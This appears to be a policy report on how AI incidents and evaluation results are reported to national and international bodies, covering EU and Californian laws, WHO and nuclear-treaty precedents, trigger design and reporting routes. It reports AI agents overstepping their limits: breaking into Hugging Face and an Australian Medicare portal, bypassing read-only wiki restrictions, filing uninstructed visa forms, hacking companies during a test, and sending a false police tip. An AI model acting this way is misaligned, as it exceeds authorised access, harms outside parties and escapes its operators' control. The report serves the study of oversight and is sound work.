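# Reporting AI incidents and evaluation results to international bodies

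## What is reported today, and to whom

AI incident reporting means notifying an authority when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such reporting systems for decades, but they are new for AI. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identified only two jurisdictions that mandated reporting for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They were China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government, and the European Union (EU), whose AI Act had not yet taken full effect. California's reporting requirement began in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois begin at the start of 2027. Test results are shared separately, mostly under voluntary agreements between companies and government testing bodies.

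Almost all reported information about AI incidents and evaluation results goes no further than a national or regional authority. No global body has a right to receive it. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for such a body, with a registry of significant security incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### The basic terms

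Developers are the companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. This definition follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. Wei and Heim give the example of a financial scam in which AI helped the perpetrators take $25.6 million. Other bodies use different definitions, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public archive that anyone can submit to, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

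A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild example. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website because the practice form had failed to load. The department processed none of them. Even this case has no settled label. US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders were harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa filings look much like one.

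An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

Government bodies that test advanced AI models are generally called AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best funded of those that regularly test such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institutes' official names change with politics. The American institute was first the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation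 and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Tests and incidents overlap more than the definitions suggest. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. A reporting system with separate offices for evaluation results and incidents would need a way to decide which office handles such a case.

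### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "reporting" for three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes them most clearly in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings and warnings. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It normally goes one way, from company to government, and is usually required by law. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, often under severe time pressure, and the developer's own staff do most of it.

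A case from Australia shows how reporting differs from incident response and information sharing. One of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's internal investigation was part of its response. A month after discovering the breach, OpenAI emailed a general public inbox of the Australian government. That email was a report, though a poor one, and OpenAI later apologised for not passing on preliminary findings sooner. Warning other developers about how the agent got in would have been information sharing.

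The Forum runs such an exchange itself, under a voluntary agreement that its six participating members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. The agreement covers ways to bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms in its first year, but its brief gives no example that an outsider could check.

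Its argument for keeping the three activities apart is stronger. A company that fears a penalty for what it tells its peers will tell them less. Companies given a tight deadline for a full causal analysis will guess. An authority that receives reports does not necessarily have the staff to act on them, which matters for any international body set up to receive reports but given few other resources. Wei and Heim reached a related conclusion from nine American safety-critical industries. They found that systems designed both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters the candid reports that learning depends on.

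The Forum also wants mandatory reporting limited to clearly defined, more serious events, with near misses reported voluntarily. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so its preference should be given somewhat less weight.

### Who receives what now

California's SB 53 is the most detailed state law in force. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate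 state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect, but the office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the cases in which agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met it. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, although no federal statute clearly supports that requirement. That month, three agencies also opened voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near misses that occur in training and testing.

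In the EU, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only providers of the most advanced of these models must report serious incidents, a duty that began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The office gained its enforcement powers a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI notified the office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the disclosure insufficient, though lawyers doubt that the Act required a report. By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic, according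 to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked both companies for information.

Safety institutes depend on developers' consent. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements are voluntary and that all five major American developers have signed one. Institutes share some of what they learn with other countries. Nine countries and the EU belong to an international network that exchanges knowledge about how to measure and evaluate models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026) goes further, committing the two countries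 to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and to explore coordinated evaluations.

The OECD comes closest to collecting information on AI incidents worldwide, but developers do not send it incident reports. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers and classifies press reports from the web. The European Commission wants EU reporting to align with the monitor and with the OECD's common reporting framework. This would make reports easier to compare, but it would not involve sending any of them abroad.

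| Recipient | What it receives | Must anyone report? | Does anything pass to other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Critical safety incidents; in California, also risk summaries | Yes in California; from the start of 2027 in New York and Illinois | California's law lists only American recipients |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents with the most advanced general-purpose models | Yes | Common formats with the OECD are an aim; no set route for reports beyond the EU |
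| AI safety institutes | Access to models, and so evaluation results | No | Testing methods, through the network; risk information between some pairs |
| OECD | Press reports of incidents | No | Yes, its monitor is public |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | No | To member companies; sharing with governments is under study |
| The public | Developers' own accounts, press coverage, open databases | No general duty | Yes, anyone can read them |

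### Why reports might need to cross borders

A model can cause harm outside its developer's country. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got past the read-only restrictions on a wiki that German software developers maintain and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently in search of tips for their task. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* also reports that the Commission received an incident report from OpenAI. Because Germany is an EU member, it has a regulator with a claim to such a report. A country with no comparable law depends on the developer to report voluntarily and on the right person seeing the report.

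Similar failures also occur at different companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, listed loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Brussels Times mentions a similar one at Alibaba, in China. The four Western companies can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but Alibaba is not a member. It is hard to say whether a warning would have prevented any of these cases, since the wiki episode came before the Hugging Face break-in and both involved OpenAI's own agents.

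Most governments cannot evaluate a frontier model. Britain can, but it needs the developer's cooperation and the tolerance of the developer's home government. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, which cut off the British institute's early access. The administration reversed the policy in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, welcomed the change but said a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Countries with no institute would have to rely on results that others chose to share.

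### The organisations that serve as models, and where the comparison is weak

Proposals for international AI reporting borrow mainly from four organisations. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, receives reports from governments about outbreaks that could spread across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material and runs three incident reporting systems, for power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning those weapons, collects declarations from member states and sends inspectors to check them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a United Nations agency, sets common rules for civil aviation, including rules for reporting and investigating accidents.

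All four deal mainly with governments and assume that a government can find out what happens on its own territory. Doctors in any country can recognise an outbreak, but knowledge of frontier models is held by a few companies, most of them in the United States and China. Officials there often know only what the companies have told them; Anthropic, for example, informed Washington about the visa forms. A treaty with 190 members could therefore depend on two governments for most of its reports. One advantage of this concentration is that a reporting system could cover most of the frontier by including very few companies.

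The other weakness is that developers control most of the evidence. Inspectors can weigh uranium or test a factory for chemical residue, and crash investigators have wreckage and a flight recorder. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy or delete, and the record of its actions is largely logs on the developer's own machines. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes recommends that developers make those logs resistant to tampering, but this is voluntary and involves no inspection.

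Developers may also fail to notice incidents. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence, as the owners of the German wiki did with 18,000 messages on their pages, but there may be no outside witness to a near miss inside a company's test environment.

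## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting trigger is the rule that determines whether a government or company must report an event. If the trigger is too narrow, other countries hear of a danger late or never. If it is too broad, the receiving body gets more reports than its staff can read. WHO's trigger for disease outbreaks is the most useful precedent, because researchers have measured how well it works. The triggers in AI laws have had no comparable test, and most apply only after harm has happened.

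### WHO's four questions

The International Health Regulations are the treaty under which 196 countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Before the treaty was revised in 2005, governments had to report only three diseases. The revision extended the duty to any health emergency of international concern, so governments needed a procedure for recognising one, as Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues explain in *Global Public Health Security* (2007). The procedure is a one-page flowchart, Annex 2. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current wording. Every country has a national contact point, an office that sends reports to WHO and answers its questions. Officials there, or elsewhere in the government, apply the flowchart to events in their own country.

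Officials first check whether the disease is on a list. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype to WHO without further assessment. Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola have spread quickly between countries before, so officials must assess every event involving them using four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause.

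1. Is the public health impact serious? The answer is "yes" if cases or deaths are high for that place and time, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? One sign is that foreign officials or international media are already asking about the event.

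The country must notify WHO if any two answers are "yes". With fewer than two, officials wait and reassess as information comes in. If they know too little to answer, the country should still keep WHO informed and consult it. Until the 2024 amendments, the text used the weaker "may".

A cluster of pneumonia deaths among hospital staff can be enough for a report before anyone has identified the disease or seen a case abroad. Cases among health workers point to a serious impact, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual.

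### How consistently officials apply it

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the national contact points, and 142 countries replied. Seven experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it. A median of 82% of contact points agreed with the experts on the five events the experts considered notifiable, but only 51%, about the rate expected from guessing, agreed on the four they considered not notifiable. The experts did not reach agreement on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

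Most contact points (64%) also broke the two-answer rule at least once. Overall, they tended to report less than the rule required. They found two criteria met in 71% of assessments but called only 66% of the events notifiable. Officials' judgement evidently prevented some false alarms. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have wrongly reported three of the four non-notifiable events instead of two, without catching significantly more of the notifiable ones.

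They disagreed most where the wording was vague. Of the ten judgements on which they were most evenly split, five concerned the "significant risk of international spread". *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 contact points, and half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Thresholds would help with dengue, where seriousness depends on how far cases have risen, but they would help less with a new threat, which is why Haustein and colleagues also count the loose wording as a strength.

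*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the flowchart on 175 past infectious disease events. An investigator applied it using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, unaware of the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The flowchart flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the 129 that they did not. Seriousness was the hardest criterion to predict. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later view only half the time, compared with 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Because the experts used retrospective versions of the same four criteria, the study measures how well early answers predict later ones, but cannot show whether those criteria are the right ones.

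Both studies were paper exercises, and evidence about real decisions is more limited. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found that 76% of contact points that had notified WHO said they relied mostly or completely on Annex 2. This figure is self-reported, and over a third of all respondents needed clearance from officials elsewhere in government before they could notify. In *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, Talwar and Kirk (2026) examined the records of 967 events and could not tell which ones Australia had passed on to WHO, or why. Any system for reporting AI incidents would benefit from keeping a log of decisions *not* to report, because without one nobody can check how officials use the trigger.

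A trigger also works only if the person applying it learns of the event. In Anema and colleagues' survey, 95% of contact points had access to data on new influenza strains, but only 29% had access to data on radiation spills. An official with no access to information from a developer's laboratory would be even less able to apply a trigger, however good its questions.

### The nuclear accident treaty

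Governments adopted a much looser trigger in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, covers accidents at reactors, at fuel and waste facilities, and in several related activities. A country must notify the IAEA and the states at risk if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if this has caused or may cause a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

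The treaty sets no radiation dose or quantity of material that would make a release significant, and it has no list of accidents that always count or questions to work through. The government with jurisdiction over the facility decides whether an accident meets the definition, and it may have strong reasons to decide that the accident is a domestic matter. It "may" notify others of accidents that fall short of the definition. A neighbour that disagrees can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but it may first have to spend a year in consultations, and countries can opt out of both procedures when they join.

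Still, the words "likely", "may" and "could" create a duty to report before anyone abroad has been harmed, a duty that current AI laws mostly lack.

### The European and Californian definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

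- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- the infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A dangerous malfunction that someone stops before it causes harm is therefore not a serious incident. Read literally, the definition also excludes a power cut that engineers reverse the next day, unless it seriously harms people, property or the environment.

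The Act attaches two reporting duties to this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category based largely on what a system is used for. Article 55 applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it is the relevant duty for frontier developers. In draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) explains only the high-risk duty and explicitly excludes Article 55. Yet the duty on frontier developers is already in force, while amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

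A "widespread infringement" also triggers reporting under Article 73. The law firm Freshfields describes it in *EU AI Act unpacked 30* as a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states at once. This is the closest thing in the two laws to an international trigger, since it covers likely harm and events in more than one country. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and only if someone has broken EU law.

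California's definition is more specific. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
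- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An incident can be reportable below these thresholds, for example if a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured.

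*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control was a late amendment. Because of this condition, if thieves copy a frontier model and nobody has yet been hurt, the definition does not require the developer to tell the state, and the developer is unlikely to see what the thieves do next. Only the clause on deception applies without any harm, and it requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. From 2027 a state agency must review every year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers are still accurate, but that review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

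### Testing a trigger on real AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a trigger for international action and tried it on ten incidents. Each incident ends as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (others need information or support) or "discard" (no international response). The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

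1. Causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
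5. Harm: has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
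| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at peak | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Chatbot users in psychological distress, at several companies | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
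| A pro-Kremlin network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
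| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Two of the "escalate" results are less certain than they appear. When the researchers compared the Grok images and the psychological harm with the numerical descriptions on their severity scale, each scored level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way of combining scores across categories. The paper still records both as passing the severity test once the individual cases had been grouped, though a stricter assessor could have rejected both at that stage.

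AI help with a weapon such as ricin is grounds for immediate escalation, but the ricin case did not pass the causation step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Under Annex 2, an event can be assessed even if its cause is unknown. That seems the better rule for weapons, since investigators may need months to establish what a suspect learned from a chatbot.

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current laws that lead to under-detection. One is requiring confirmed harm before an event must be reported, even when the developer can see only the danger. They would drop that requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect. They quote a definition from the whistleblower section of SB 53, which also counts property damage from stolen weights. The definition that governs reporting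 is narrower, which strengthens their point.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado also object to thresholds that nobody can test in practice. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach it and find signs of a breach in its own data. They suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins before an incident happens. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but can leave out many incidents. For example, a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall well short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Californian clauses on stolen weights and loss of control probably wouldn't cover it either, because they require death or bodily injury. The clause on deception would apply only if a model had deceived its developer.

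The two remaining patterns concern harm that builds up. Current laws mostly assess incidents one at a time and assume that each has a beginning and an end. Neither approach suits distress among chatbot users. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that required a report whenever such users existed would apply all the time. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed it. AI companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not equivalent, and both companies have published snapshots rather than continuous figures.

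A walkthrough like this is good at finding where a rule breaks down, such as a missing category of harm or a question that needs data nobody has. It cannot measure accuracy, because the people who wrote the criteria also chose and graded the incidents, and no independent panel determined the right answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. Nearly all the cases were already well known, so the exercise doesn't show how many of the thousands of minor events in a year the criteria would wrongly flag. It also doesn't show whether two officials would reach the same result. Haustein and colleagues' method would be easy to apply here, by sending the same ten summaries to every AI safety institute and comparing the answers.

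### Adding up related incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to add together related computer incidents that have the same root cause, then compare the total with thresholds their own staff can measure. Gomez and colleagues list thresholds of more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, effects in at least two member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. Small failures can therefore become reportable together. The EU's AI law has no such requirement, and SB 53 ties its definition of catastrophic risk to "a single incident".

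DORA's approach would suit repeated failures by one company's agents. It would work less well for similar failures at different developers, because each firm adds up only its own incidents. Detecting those requires a body that receives reports from several companies, which is one of the better arguments for an international body. But that body could add up small incidents only if companies reported them, and they wouldn't have to if only serious harm triggered a report. To solve this, each developer could submit a count of incidents by type of failure, without a full report on every case. The counts would be of little use unless all the companies used the same categories.

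Developers would still miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado note that campaigns like the Russian ones left no signal in any developer's systems; intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### What false alarms cost

An overly broad trigger can add many false alarms without catching more of the events that matter, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 5,000 events a year are candidates for an international report and 20 of them need action abroad. A trigger that catches 90% of the 20 yields 18 useful reports. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,980, it adds about 100 false alarms, for a total of about 118 reports. If it wrongly flags 10%, the total rises to about 516, but the number of useful reports is still 18.

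The table also includes two triggers for comparison. One is narrow and catches half of the important events while flagging almost nothing else. The other has the error rates that Edelstein and colleagues measured for WHO's flowchart.

| Illustrative trigger | Important events caught (of 20) | False alarms | Total reports | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
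| Broad: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | 100 | 118 | 15% |
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 18 | 498 | 516 | 3% |
| WHO flowchart's measured rates | 19 | 3,088 | 3,107 | 0.6% |

Most flagged events are false alarms because unimportant events are so much more common than important ones. In Edelstein and colleagues' sample, about one event in four mattered, so over a third of the flagged events were real concerns. If only one in 250 mattered, the same error rates would overwhelm the receiving body with false alarms. This calculation illustrates the effect of rarity and is not a forecast, because the sample consisted of outbreaks notable enough to enter the scientific literature, and working officials discard trivial events before they use the flowchart.

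The broad trigger catches eight more important events than the narrow one but adds 95 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra event. If an analyst needs a day to dismiss a false alarm, that is 12 days' work to learn of, say, a stolen frontier model. Few governments would consider that too much. Going from 2% to 10% is much harder to justify. Even if the looser wording caught all 20 events, it would add about 200 false alarms for each of the two extra events.

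So the case for breadth depends on keeping the share of wrongly flagged events low, which is hard with vague questions. WHO's four questions would be especially loose if governments copied them for AI. Companies sell the leading models in many countries at once, so the answer to the question about international spread would nearly always be "yes". Any event that was either serious or unusual would then qualify. A short list of observable facts, like WHO's four diseases, should produce fewer false alarms. Good candidates include the theft of a frontier model's weights and an agent breaking into an outside computer system, as happened at Hugging Face. Neither requires anyone to estimate harm. Governments would still need questions for events that nobody thought to list.

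Items on such a list would often be near misses, because the duty to report would apply even if no harm followed. Disasters are rare, so a system that covers only disasters will provide few lessons until it is too late for them to help. This is a strong reason to make reporting mandatory for some near misses. Aviation rules already require investigation of some near misses, without assigning blame. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses.

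The case for requiring reports of *all* near misses is weaker. Suppose, again for illustration, that this raised the number of candidate events from 5,000 to 20,000 and the number worth acting on from 20 to 40. The receiving body would then get 36 useful reports instead of 18, but about 435 reports in all, and the useful share would fall from 15% to 8%. The boundary of what counts as a near miss is also unclear. A developer that tests its safeguards properly will make them fail many times a week, and a duty to report every failure would penalize it for testing. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for voluntary reporting is reasonable for these lesser cases. They are also less urgent, so analysts could read them in batches without holding up a report of a stolen model.

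## Choosing the route from developer to international body

Once an event counts as reportable, the report has to get from the developer to people abroad who can use it. The developer can tell its government, which then tells the international body, or it can write to the body directly. National AI safety institutes can also pass reports to each other, or two governments can set up a private channel. Each additional office that handles a report can delay or stop it. In autumn 2026, governments, scientists and the United Nations (UN) put forward at least seven plans that involve incident reporting, but most of the texts leave the route vague.

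### Through the state

WHO and the OPCW both receive reports through national authorities. Under the International Health Regulations, a hospital or laboratory tells its own country's health authorities, who should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event meets the criteria, the national contact point has 24 hours from that assessment to notify WHO under Article 6. WHO must be able to reach the contact point at all times. However, a ministry can delay the notification deadline by delaying the assessment, because the 24 hours don't run from the first case.

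The OPCW's system is slower, since it handles routine declarations more than emergencies. The treaty obliges every member to set up a national authority and to pass laws that apply the treaty to companies on its territory. A plant that makes more than a set amount of certain chemicals files a declaration with the national authority, which sends the country's declarations to the OPCW. The duty to legislate is the part most worth copying for AI, because a government that has passed such a law cannot later claim that it lacked the power to ask companies for this information.

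On this route, the government or any of several offices within it can block a report. Many of the health contact points in Packer and colleagues' survey had to clear notifications with other officials. A government that wants to protect a leading AI company might take even longer.

Letting the affected country report too would be a partial remedy. The country where an outbreak starts usually has the facts, but an AI incident often affects computers outside the developer's home country. Once Australia had found OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, it could have told a global body without asking the US government. If both countries had a duty to report, neither could block the other's report. This doesn't help with a near miss inside a Californian laboratory, which only the US government could report.

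Most governments that want AI incidents reported seem to have the state route in mind. On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They call on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They separately ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not list receiving incident reports among its tasks. It is unclear whether they want a central body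 to collect reports or only want countries to send them to one another.

The organisers had not settled what form international oversight should take. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb would personally prefer a new UN institution like the IAEA but left the matter open to avoid losing countries wary of the UN. Støre saw the G7 and G20, groups of large economies, as more focused forums for continuing the discussion.

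The United States, China, Britain and France were absent when the call was launched, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. By 28 October, leaders of 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The call is not binding and does not create an agency.

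António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar appeal on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He argued that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include reporting serious incidents across borders. However, Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's closing text as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

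The newest plan is Britain's, which the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, will outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, and describes the aim as a regulatory coalition of the willing. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so its members would probably have to send reports to each other unless they create an office to receive them.

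### Directly from the company

The scientists' open letter of 13 October, whose published list has 406 signatures, proposes a shorter route. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the signatories want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure (a model getting out of the environment meant to confine it) to a new international body, which would eventually make the reports public. The body would also set containment standards. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) says reporting would be compulsory, but the letter itself gives the body no legal power over anyone. The signatories want governments and technical experts to help design the body.

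Reporting directly to an international body avoids the government official who might hold up a report. The company's own executives and lawyers can still be slow, as OpenAI was over the Medicare breach and Google over its model's hacks. Only states can compel companies to report, so mandatory direct reporting still needs national laws that name the international body as a recipient. Voluntary reporting doesn't need such laws, and companies already send the OECD voluntary reports on how they manage risk.

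A home government can also close this route by forbidding companies to send incident reports abroad if it thinks them too sensitive, much as the US government briefly cut off the British institute's early access to models. As a safeguard, the company could send its first short notice to its own government and the international body at the same time. Officials could then object to further details, but they would be too late to stop the warning unless they had banned such notices in advance.

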